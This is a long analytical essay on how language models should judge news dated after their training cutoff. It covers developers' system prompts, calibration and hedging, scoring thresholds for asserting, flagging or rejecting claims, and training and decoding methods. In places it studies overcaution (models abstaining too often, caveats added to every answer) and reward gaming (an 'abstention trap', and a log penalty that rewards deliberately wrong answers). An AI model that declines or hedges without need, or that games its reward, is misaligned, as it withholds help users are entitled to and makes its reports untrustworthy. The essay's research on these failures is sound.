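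Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page, reproduces the English system prompt of September 1 for the Claude apps. It gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. Anthropic tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from the present, and software fills in the current date. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff that it can't verify without searching.

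A model that followed this rule would not have answered "That didn't happen" when a journalist asked about Maduro's capture. It also helps to compare the model to an informed person who had heard no news since June 2026. That person would expect some new presidents and chief executives on learning that it was December 2027.

The two instructions can conflict, though. Suppose one user mentions that a company has a new chief executive, and another that the Atlantic has dried up. Under one instruction, the model should neither confirm nor deny these claims, because both concern the period after its cutoff. But an informed person from June 2026 would find the first claim quite likely and tell the second user that theirs was false. The model should respond as the informed person would, because what it knows about oceans still applies after its cutoff.

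Anthropic also tells Fable 5.1 to say when it can't verify a name, figure or other fact it states. Without search, a model can verify almost nothing outside mathematics and the text in front of it, so if it followed this instruction literally, it would add a warning to nearly every sentence. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, since it asks for brief caveats elsewhere in the same prompt. The newer prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, omits the instruction but has the same rule about later events, with a cutoff of May 2026.

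The February and April 2026 prompts collected in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) were stricter and required Claude to say so if it was not "absolutely certain" that something it recalled was true and relevant. A careful model is rarely absolutely certain of anything. By November, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) no longer included the word "absolutely", although that model's original prompt had.

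### Facts written into the prompt

Anthropic's February 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had defeated Kamala Harris in 2024. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. It had an early cutoff and had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the statement in April, which Willison attributes to Opus 4.7's later cutoff of January 2026.

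The dates suggest a slightly different history, because Opus 4.6 had a reliable cutoff of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so its training data should already have covered who was president. Anthropic had also left the line out of the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out on February 17 with a cutoff of August 2025. Four months of news may have been too little to outweigh years of text about an earlier false claim of victory. Or Anthropic may have copied the line from older prompts and stopped when it seemed unnecessary.

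A fact written into a prompt can also go out of date. A line that names the current president becomes false if a new president takes office while the model is still in use, and the model may still believe it because it has good reason to trust its developer. Anthropic avoided this problem by dating each event in its notice to Opus 5 about the suspended models. The model can safely confirm the events from that notice alone, because users can't write in the system prompt and Anthropic knows when it suspended its own models.

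Google's prompting guide for Gemini 3 suggests that developers state the current year and the model's cutoff in their instructions. This helps a model recognise that a report about last month could be true, but not judge whether it is. For products that answer from supplied documents, Google also suggests telling the model to use only the facts in those documents. Jeripity Venkata found that models under a similar instruction adopted false sentences nearly every time, so Google's instruction is suitable only when the developer has checked the documents.

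### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking places hedged answers sensibly, but a model can't decide when to hedge from the ranking alone, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

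In its October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from mistakes, and cites an incorrect medication dose as an example of a mistake. It also tells the model to ignore instructions in web pages by default, but that rule doesn't help the model decide which claims to believe.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 18 update that clarified how to handle "false or unsupported premises". The difference between the two matters for news. When Earp asked why Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize, his premise was true but unsupported by what ChatGPT had learned in training. ChatGPT should have looked it up but corrected him instead.

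OpenAI revised the document again on October 29. According to the summary in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the guidance now centres on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and OpenAI has removed most of its detailed advice on style. This probably gives the model more discretion over when to hedge.

None of these documents guarantees that a model will behave as its developer wants. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

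### Instructions for when search is on

The rule against confirming or denying later events applies to a model that can't look them up. When a user turns search on, Claude receives further instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from the published prompt and got the reply that Anthropic adds separate blocks of text for features such as web search and citations. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits what other users have extracted.

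One such extraction, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* (2026), compares Claude's instructions in March and April 2026. The April instructions require Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and add that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." Their examples of such questions include who holds a role, what something costs and whether a law still applies.

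If the extraction is accurate, the instruction is sound for this kind of question, because a model can be very confident of a name that an election has since made out of date. Models tend to search less often when a question has no word such as "currently", and the instruction covers those questions too. It doesn't cover what to do when the search results are poor or contradict each other, so the model still needs to judge how sure it is.

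### Calibration and hedging

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its statements are true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims a probability of 80%. It is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are true, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 are.

A model can be well calibrated and still not be much use. Suppose 70 of 100 news reports are true. A model that gives every report a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which reports to believe. A second model gives 50 of the reports a probability of 96%, and 48 of those are true. It gives the other 50 a probability of 44%, and 22 of those are true. The second model is equally well calibrated, but it also separates most of the false reports from the true ones, since 28 of the 30 false reports are in the lower group.

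Hedging is the use of words such as "reportedly", "probably" or "I'm not sure", which may not match the model's confidence. For example, a model can write "possibly" when it is 95% sure of a claim, or state the claim flatly when it is only 55% sure. Adding hedges to every answer makes a model sound careful without improving its calibration.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' hedges match their uncertainty. The researchers estimated a model's uncertainty from how much its answers varied when it was asked the same question several times, then compared this with how decisive its wording was. Across a wide range of models and tasks, the two matched poorly, and ordinary instructions to express uncertainty helped only a little. More elaborate prompts that asked models to reflect on their confidence helped much more.

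Even a perfect score on that test would not solve the problem of outdated facts. A model that learned from thousands of pages that Anna Berg heads a company will name her every time, so by this measure it should sound certain, although there is a 22% chance that she left within fifteen months of the cutoff. For any fact that can change, a model has to lower its confidence as more time passes after its cutoff, however consistent its answers are.

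Models have similar problems with declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 sets of questions, including questions that have false premises or need information newer than the model's. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse, on average, at recognising when not to answer. A carefully written system prompt helped. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

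Models can also abstain too much, as Mistral Small did on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback. The update was meant to reduce both needless hedging and needless certainty, which is consistent with the finding that models' wording doesn't match their uncertainty, whether they hedge or sound certain.

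The wording of an answer affects what people believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right.

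### How sure is sure enough?

A simple scoring rule can turn a probability into a decision. Suppose a correct assertion earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and a flagged answer earns nothing. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, stating it as fact earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

This is above zero only when

p > c/(1 + c).

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, *c* is 1 and the model should assert any claim that is more likely than not to be true. If the penalty is four times the reward, the claim needs to be more than 80% likely to be true. That threshold rises to 95% when *c* is 19 and to 99% when *c* is 99.

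Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, starting from the required confidence and working out the penalty. They point out that most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes *c* 0, so a model gets the best score by always guessing.

Under this rule, if *c* is 4, the model that gives each of the 100 reports 70% should flag them all, and it scores 0. If it asserted them all, it would get 70 right and 30 wrong and score −50. The second model asserts the 50 reports it rates at 96%, gets 48 right and 2 wrong, and scores 40.

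In the test that Mowshowitz reported, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly and about 41% wrongly. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the credit for a correct one, Gemini would have scored better by declining every question.

Rejecting a claim means asserting that it is false, so it needs the same justification as accepting it. If the penalty for a wrong denial is also 4, the model should reject a claim only when its probability is below 20%, and flag it between 20% and 80%. The penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a claim often differ. Telling a customer that a sound bank has closed could start a panic, while telling a customer that a closed bank is open could make them lose their savings. If the penalty for the second mistake is 99, the model should deny the closure only when its probability is below 1%. In the earlier example, the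 probability that the bank had closed was 9% after a single report, so the model should flag the claim.

A flag is usually worth more than nothing, which the rule doesn't account for. If a flagged answer earns *b* points, the threshold for asserting rises to (c + b)/(1 + c). With *c* at 4 and *b* at 0.2, the model needs to be 84% confident instead of 80%. The more useful a model's flags are, the more confident it should be before asserting a claim.

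When a model is unsure of a claim, searching again is often better than accepting, flagging or rejecting it immediately. Suppose correctly accepting or rejecting a claim earns 1 point, flagging it earns 0, and another search loses 0.05 points for the time and money it takes. If the search has an even chance of settling the question, and the model flags the claim when it doesn't, searching earns 0.45 points on average. A model should therefore flag a claim mainly when it has no search tool, or when it has searched properly and the claim is still in doubt.

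A model can also change a claim to one it is sure enough to assert. It may be only 60% sure that a minister has resigned but 99% sure that a particular newspaper has reported the resignation. The second claim gives the reader almost as much information and identifies the source, though the model must check that the newspaper published the report, as the fake *Le Point* video showed. Adding a date can also make a claim safe enough to assert, as in "Berg headed the company in June 2026".

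### Five cases

The table applies the rule to five claims a model might read in a search result. The estimates of how much harm a mistake could do are judgements, and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Claim | Probability that it is true | Cost of a wrong assertion | Probability needed to assert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company has a new chief executive | 93% | 4 | 80% | Accept |
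| Soldiers have overthrown a government | 91% | 19 | 95% | Flag |
| The maximum dose of a drug has changed | 95% | 99 | 99% | Flag |
| Someone has proved a famous conjecture | 99.5% | 4 | 80% | Accept |
| A rise from 80 to 100 is a rise of 20% | Almost 0 | 4 | 80% | Reject |

**A new chief executive.** The 93% comes from the earlier example, in which a model reads a report of Berg's departure fifteen months after its cutoff. The model should answer, "Tom Reyes is the chief executive. He replaced Anna Berg last month, according to the company's announcement." It doesn't need to mention its cutoff or express surprise. If it has no search tool and has read no report, the chance that Berg is still in charge is 78%, just under the threshold, so it should say, "Anna Berg was chief executive in June 2026, but I can't check whether she still is."

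The model may need to answer differently on the same evidence when the stakes are higher. If a user has received an email from Reyes asking for a large payment, the loss from a wrong answer could be far greater than 4, so 93% is no longer enough. The model should tell the user to call the company on a number they already have.

On any given day, the odds of a coup in a particular country are perhaps 1 to 10,000. Suppose an established news agency is 5,000 times as likely to report a coup if there is one as if there isn't. Its report raises the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A second agency has its own reporter in the capital but may also be relying on the first, so its report multiplies the odds by only 20, which raises the probability to 91%. That would be enough to accept a claim that a company has changed its chief executive, but not a claim of a coup, because a false report of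 a coup could cause panic or lead someone to cancel a journey home.

The model should say, "Two news agencies report that soldiers have entered the presidential palace, but it isn't clear yet who controls the government." This separates what reporters could see from the conclusion that the government has fallen, which is harder to establish in the first hours. The model shouldn't deny the coup, even when there is only one report and the claim is more likely false than true, because someone in the capital who reads that nothing has happened might go outside. If the user comes back an hour later, the model should search again.

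A health website may list a lower maximum daily dose for a medicine than the one the model learned in training. Even if the model assigns a 95% probability to the website being right, a mistake could injure someone. Keeping to the dose learned in training is no safer, because it could be out of date. The model should say, "This website says the maximum dose has changed, but I couldn't confirm that on the official label, so please check with a pharmacist before you take it."

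By late October 2026, Anthropic had written a similar rule into the prompt for Opus 5. It covers only medicines for children and doesn't apply to requests from health professionals. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. It then searches for the product's label and checks it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government website. If it finds the label, it reports the dose given there. If it can't search or can't find the label, it gives no dose from memory and directs the user to the printed label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule specifies what the model needs to be sure enough to answer, which makes it more useful than a general instruction to be careful with medical questions. The model has to open the label, because search extracts rarely included the changed clause in Walters and colleagues' test.

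A model may have learned that a famous conjecture has been open for a century, but someone could have proved it since the training cutoff. Suppose the model puts the chance of this at 2%. A post by an unknown author announcing a proof should barely change that estimate, because such posts appear every year whether or not anyone has succeeded.

The model should accept the claim if mathematicians report that a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, has accepted the proof. A false proof would be very unlikely to pass, provided someone has confirmed that the program checked the right statement. If such a report is 10,000 times as likely when the proof is correct, the probability rises from 2% to 99.5%. The model should say, "Yes, mathematicians have a proof, and a proof checker has verified it." Calling the problem open or writing "claimed proof" would be a mistake, because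 the 2% already accounts for the hundred years of failed attempts.

When a page contradicts arithmetic, the model should point out the error. For example, if an article reports that a company's sales rose by 20%, from $80 million to $100 million, the model should say, "The article gives a rise of 20%, but a rise from $80 million to $100 million is 25%, so at least one of its figures is wrong."

This is the only one of the five claims that the model can check without relying on anyone's report. The arithmetic can't have changed since the cutoff, and the claim is wrong however reputable its publisher is. The model can check its working with a calculator. But the calculation shows only that the three figures are inconsistent. The percentage is most likely the mistake, though the journalist could also have miscopied one of the sales figures, so the model should look for the company's accounts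 before it tells the user what the sales were.

### Deferring, resisting and warning too often

Some people think a model should simply report what it finds. Journalists and officials know what happened in the months after the model's cutoff, and the model doesn't. Most pages are right about most things, and a user who turns on search has asked for what the web contains, not for the model's opinion of it. Every public denial of Maduro's capture came from a system that relied on its training instead of the news. On this view, a model that questions a newspaper's reporting will do more harm than good.

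This is a good argument for deferring to sources with a strong record on the kind of claim they are making. It is a weaker argument for deferring to sources in general, because if models repeat whatever they find, forging pages becomes more profitable, more people will do it, and web pages will become less reliable. A model can still defer a good deal without taking this risk if it names its source, since a reader who sees an unfamiliar website can decide how far to trust it.

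One reason for a model to resist a retrieved claim is that many people use the same model. A popular assistant could repeat a hoax to millions of people in a day, while a person who fell for it might tell a few friends. A model was also trained on far more text than any single page contains, and sometimes what it learned in training is right and the page is old, as in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

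A popular assistant also repeats its wrong denials to millions of people. Its training helps it judge only facts that were settled before the cutoff and seldom change, such as a birthplace or a law of physics, and is little help in judging who won an election last week. When a model has good reason to doubt a report, it should usually search again before denying it. If it finds three independent confirmations, it has lost only a few seconds.

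A more practical objection is that this much caution will produce warnings that nobody reads. If a model adds "this may be out of date" to every answer, the warning is equally likely to appear with right and wrong answers (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. It also takes up space and may lead people to skip a warning that matters. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for fewer or shorter caveats.

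The objection is correct about constant flagging, and a model that flags everything scores 0 under the scoring rule. But selective flags help the reader find mistakes. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If the model flags all 100, the reader has to check every answer to find the 10 mistakes. If it flags 20 answers and 8 of those are wrong, the reader can find most of the mistakes by checking 20, and only 2 of the 80 unflagged answers are wrong.

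To flag claims selectively, a model has to know which of its answers are doubtful, and the research on hedging suggests that models are not yet good at this. Developers can still reduce useless warnings by having the model leave out any that couldn't affect what the user does next. For example, the model can skip an explanation of its training data when a user is settling a bet about a football transfer. If a user is about to miss a registration deadline, the model should warn them that the date came from a page about the previous election and link to the office that can confirm the new one.

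## How can a model be trained to weigh new evidence well?

A developer can write careful rules into a system prompt, but how a model applies them depends on its training. Researchers have tried several ways to train models to weigh evidence better. Most of these methods make a model either accept more pages, both true and false, or reject more of both. A few have made models accept more true pages and fewer false ones, in tests that did not use real news from after the training cutoff.

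### Training a model to follow the page

One approach is to fine-tune a model on passages that contradict its memory. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) changed "Hungary" to "Russia" in a true passage about where officials met to dissolve the Warsaw Pact, and trained the model to answer "Russia (from context)". When a passage did not contain the answer, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the passage, followed by "(irrelevant context)".

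After this training, Google's PaLM 540B gave the altered answer 24 times as often as the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, and did about as well on normal questions. It also got better at ignoring irrelevant pages. Each model needs a new set of examples, because its own answers are part of the training data.

The study also suggests why some earlier models kept relying on memorized answers. In many ordinary training examples, the page doesn't contain the answer but the model is still rewarded for giving it, so the model learns to ignore pages. T5 XXL, a smaller model, followed altered pages 37% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 69% of the time after training on cleaner examples, even though none of the cleaner examples contained altered facts.

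In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give two answers, one from the page and one from memory. If a passage about Ukraine's borders was altered to name Brazil instead, the correct output was Brazil from the page and Ukraine from memory. Accuracy on altered passages rose from 66.8% to 84.9%, while accuracy on unaltered ones fell by about one point. This format would suit news, because it would show readers when a newspaper names Tom Reyes but the model remembers Anna Berg. But the two answers were not fully separate. In one example, altering the page changed the "memory" answer from Scott Disick to Kanye West.

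Both studies count it as a success when a model repeats an altered page, but on the open web the same behavior makes a model repeat forgeries. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) still adds altered passages to its training data to make a model rely more on retrieved text. Such training can also degrade a model's existing knowledge, as often happened when Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) fine-tuned models to reason from premises that contradict known facts (*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*).

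### Training a model to judge the page

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) aim for what they call situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether the retrieved page is right or wrong. Their training examples are pairs of explanations. When the model's own answer is wrong and the page is right, the researchers tell the model so and ask it to explain why. They then tell it, falsely, that its answer is right and the page is wrong, and ask it to explain that too. They build pairs in the same way from cases where the model's answer is right and the page is wrong. Training with direct preference optimisation then makes the honest explanations more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

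The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly before and after this training. The false pages for RedditQA were real posts by people who were mistaken, while language models wrote the false pages for the other sets.

| Questions | No page | Right page, before and after | False page, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 89.8 → 87.5 | 9.7 → 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 → 85.3 | 12.0 → 61.0 |
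| PopQA | 43.0 | 98.3 → 89.3 | 14.3 → 42.7 |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 91.3 → 70.0 | 2.7 → 29.3 |

The method works well when the model already knows most of the answers. It does less well on FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts and is the closest test to news. Training raised accuracy there by 27 points when the page was false but lowered it by 21 points when the page was right. If half the pages are right, overall accuracy improves slightly with training, but if nine in ten are right, it falls from 82% to 66%. The trained model does better only when fewer than about 56% of pages are right, and a search engine that returned so few right pages would be very poor.

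Stronger models may not need this training. When Huang and colleagues warned GPT-4o that the page might be wrong and asked it to use its own judgement, its average score across correct and incorrect pages rose by 24 points.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) develops the idea by scoring how well the model could answer a question from memory alone. It summarises the resulting behaviour as trusting memory if the score is above 0.7 and examining the page otherwise. This approach is risky for news, because a model's score on a question about Berg's job would be just as high after she had left.

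### What reinforcement learning can and can't teach

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

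One worry is that reinforcement learning makes models more stubborn, because the familiar answer usually earns the reward. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using tiny models trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but one chest in twenty has a changed lock that only a hammer can open. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if that chance is above 44%.

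Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching those chances. They had also learned how often each kind of lock changes, which suggests that a model can pick up change rates from its training text. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 10% and 77%. The models had become more decisive and earned more reward, but their choices no longer matched the chance that the lock had changed. Rewarding outcomes alone therefore won't teach a model to express doubt.

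The results were worse when the original games rarely showed anyone switching to the hammer in time. When this happened in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the hammer became even rarer. Training longer, with four to eight times as many attempts, helped 15 of 20 runs learn to switch at the 1-in-232 level. A run had even odds of success when about 35 groups could be expected to include at least one attempt that switched and won.

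These models are thousands of times smaller than an assistant, and a failed key is simpler evidence than a news report. But the finding suggests that reinforcement learning could strengthen a model's habit of treating news from after its cutoff as fiction. If the model nearly always does this, it will seldom accept a true report and be rewarded for it. A developer could avoid this by first fine-tuning the model on examples of correctly accepting such reports.

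Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to search, with a reward based on the final answer. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) tested one such method, Search-R1, on facts added to Wikidata in late 2021 or mid-2025. The table compares Search-R1 with plain retrieval, which adds search results to the prompt without special training. It shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, averaged over three difficulty levels.

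| Model | Plain retrieval, 2021 facts | Search-R1, 2021 facts | Plain retrieval, 2025 facts | Search-R1, 2025 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 44.9 | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 38.0 | 16.1 | 21.0 |

Search training improved results on new facts by only about five points, and some of that gain could be chance, since each set had 300 questions. A second method, SSRL, did worse than plain retrieval for Qwen on the 2025 facts. The reward may also make models too trusting. If nearly every page in training is accurate, a model can earn the full reward by believing all of them, without learning to detect false ones. Developers can address this by planting false pages during training, which is easier with a stored collection than with a live search engine.

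### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also depend on how confident the model was. A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened and gives a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the report that Reyes has replaced Berg. If the report is true, the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it is false, the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81.

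Now suppose that 70% of such reports are true. On average, a forecast of 90% costs

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25,

while a forecast of 70% costs

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If the true probability is *p* and the model outputs *q*, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a probability that is too high or too low increases the expected penalty.

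In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. A model that truthfully states its probability p of being right then scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% scores −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

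Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required linking two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. Average calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with a new one, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward, and 0.21 after training with the new one. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also scoring the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

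A reward of this kind suits news well because a model can't get a low penalty by always relying on memory or always relying on the page. But the reward makes confidence match accuracy only on questions like those in training. If the training questions all concern the months before the cutoff, nothing in training teaches the model to become less sure of Berg as time passes.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

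A simpler reward scores whole answers and ranks declining above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule for asserting a claim, a model trained with these values should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Under the usual reward, which gives 0 for both declining and being wrong, models soon almost never declined.

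The difference arises because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly three times and declines once. Under the usual reward, all four attempts earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them. TruthRL's reward gives an average of −0.75, so declining, which earns 0, is better than average and becomes more likely.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can make it decline too often. Early in training, a weak model seldom answers correctly, so most of the groups of responses that affect its willingness to decline contain only wrong answers and refusals, and declining always earns the higher reward. According to *KARL* (2026), a fixed reward for declining can push a model into an "abstention trap" before it has discovered what it can answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language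 Models* (2026) found that the size of this reward controls the balance between answering and declining. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards declining to answer as highly as answering correctly, so a model could earn full marks by declining every question. Qwen3-8B instead declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the researchers, this is because keeping the correct answers and dropping the doubtful ones raises the reward with the least change in behaviour.

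A model that can search should usually do so before declining to answer. A generous reward for "I don't know" could teach the model to decline without searching, as Mistral Small often did. A developer could prevent this by rewarding the model for declining only when the pages it could have found don't settle the question. Damani and colleagues' examples with missing paragraphs would work for this, since the developer knows which examples lack the evidence.

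### Leaving the weights alone

Training is expensive, so some researchers change how a model uses a page without changing its weights. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, runs the model twice for every token, once with the page and once without. It then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

combined score = (1 + α) × score with the page − α × score without the page.

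The number α sets how strongly the method favours the page, and at 0 the model answers as usual. Suppose Reyes scores 2 and Berg scores 1 when the model has the page, while Reyes scores 0 and Berg scores 3 when it doesn't. Between those two names, the model with the page would normally choose Reyes with a probability of 73%. With α at 1, Reyes scores 4 and Berg scores −1, and the probability rises above 99%. This helps if the page is true, but if the page is forged, it makes the model more certain of a false answer.

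Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, measured both effects. They changed only the facts supplied with each question, so any change in the answer came from those facts. Their score is correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, and declining to answer counts as zero.

AdaCAD is a version of context-aware decoding that raises α when the model's probabilities with and without the page differ more. When Llama 3.1 8B received correct facts, it scored 55.7 on its own and 66.8 with AdaCAD, which was higher than with any other method tested. When it received false facts about questions it could answer from memory, it answered 20% of them wrongly on its own, 48% with context-aware decoding and 70% with AdaCAD.

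AdaCAD fails here because a large difference shows only that the page and the model's memory disagree, not which is right. When the facts were false, its average α was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether there is a conflict before choosing how to decode, and reports better results than earlier decoding methods. Detecting a conflict still doesn't establish whether the page or the model's memory is correct.

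*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* tested having models discard bad pages before they answer. This filter helped GPT-5.4-mini but not every model in the study, and it adds time to each search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the filter.

| Wrong pages in the set | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
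|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 64.6 → 62.5 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 56.8 → 61.1 |
| Outdated or on a slightly different question | 55.6 → 52.8 | 61.8 → 58.3 | 51.4 → 55.9 |
| The same, plus redated and invented | 43.1 → 57.6 | 43.1 → 59.0 | 34.8 → 19.8 |
| The same, with addresses hidden | 34.0 → 43.1 | 34.7 → 43.1 | 28.6 → 18.9 |

Filtering helped GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen a lot against forgeries but lowered their scores by up to about three points when the pages were genuine. GLM showed the opposite pattern and lost up to 15 points on the deceptive sets. It may have discarded the correct pages, leaving them unavailable when it answered.

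Huang and colleagues had already found that filtering can fail when they asked models to delete untrue sentences from a page before using it. Averaged over correct and false pages, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 46.4%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 53.9% to 55.1%. A model can recognise an untrue sentence about a recent event only if it already knows what happened or has other pages to compare.

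### Teaching a model about its own situation

A model might also weigh news better if it knew more about when people will use it. Its developer could add training documents explaining that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, that people will use it for a year or two afterwards, and that many office-holders will change during that time. Or the developer could fine-tune it on conversations dated well after the cutoff, in which the assistant accepts well-sourced news without surprise.

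Earlier experiments suggest that fine-tuning can have some effect, but not always the intended one. Year-shifted fine-tuning reliably changed the year that models stated, but usually not the year their verb tenses implied. A model might therefore learn to say that its knowledge is old and still treat a report from 2027 as fiction. Sutradhar and Roger's fine-tuning on invented documents did change how a small model treated claims in its prompt, but made it accept false ones.

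Examples that show the model what to do with the information are probably more useful than documents. One useful design would pair the same report with different dates. In the earlier example, a report of Berg's departure should get a probability of about 3% one day after the cutoff and 93% after fifteen months. A model that gave the same figure for both dates would get a worse Brier score.

To score such examples, the developer has to know what happened after the cutoff. It could end the pretraining data at the end of June and write the examples from news of July to September. But this covers only the first three months after the cutoff, and the average conversation may take place more than a year after it. For longer gaps, the developer could fine-tune an older model to find out whether the method works, or use invented worlds with known rates of change, like the puzzle with the chests.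 The examples also need to include false reports dated after the cutoff, because otherwise the model may learn that all such reports are true.

### Does following new evidence make a model easier to fool?

It does when training or decoding simply pushes a model towards the page. Like the rules "trust memory" and "trust the page", any fixed policy does well or badly depending on the share of pages that are right. Pham Van and Tran give the general formula. If that share is π, and a method scores S₁ on right pages and S₀ on wrong ones, its overall score is

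π × S₁ + (1 − π) × S₀.

A method that scores 70 on right pages and −60 on wrong ones averages 57 when 90% of pages are right and −27.5 when only 25% are. No setting chosen in advance can be best in both cases unless the method distinguishes right pages from wrong ones perfectly.

Training can still improve both scores at once if it teaches the model to tell true pages from false ones. The best evidence comes from *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), which introduces a training method called Knowledgeable-R1. The model answers each question with and without a page, and half the pages are false. The program tests how probable the answer from memory is when the page is present, and rewards whichever source gives the correct answer. It also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model doesn't abandon its memory altogether.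 The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one kind of question, which required several steps of reasoning.

| Training | Right pages | False pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 72.0% | 24.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

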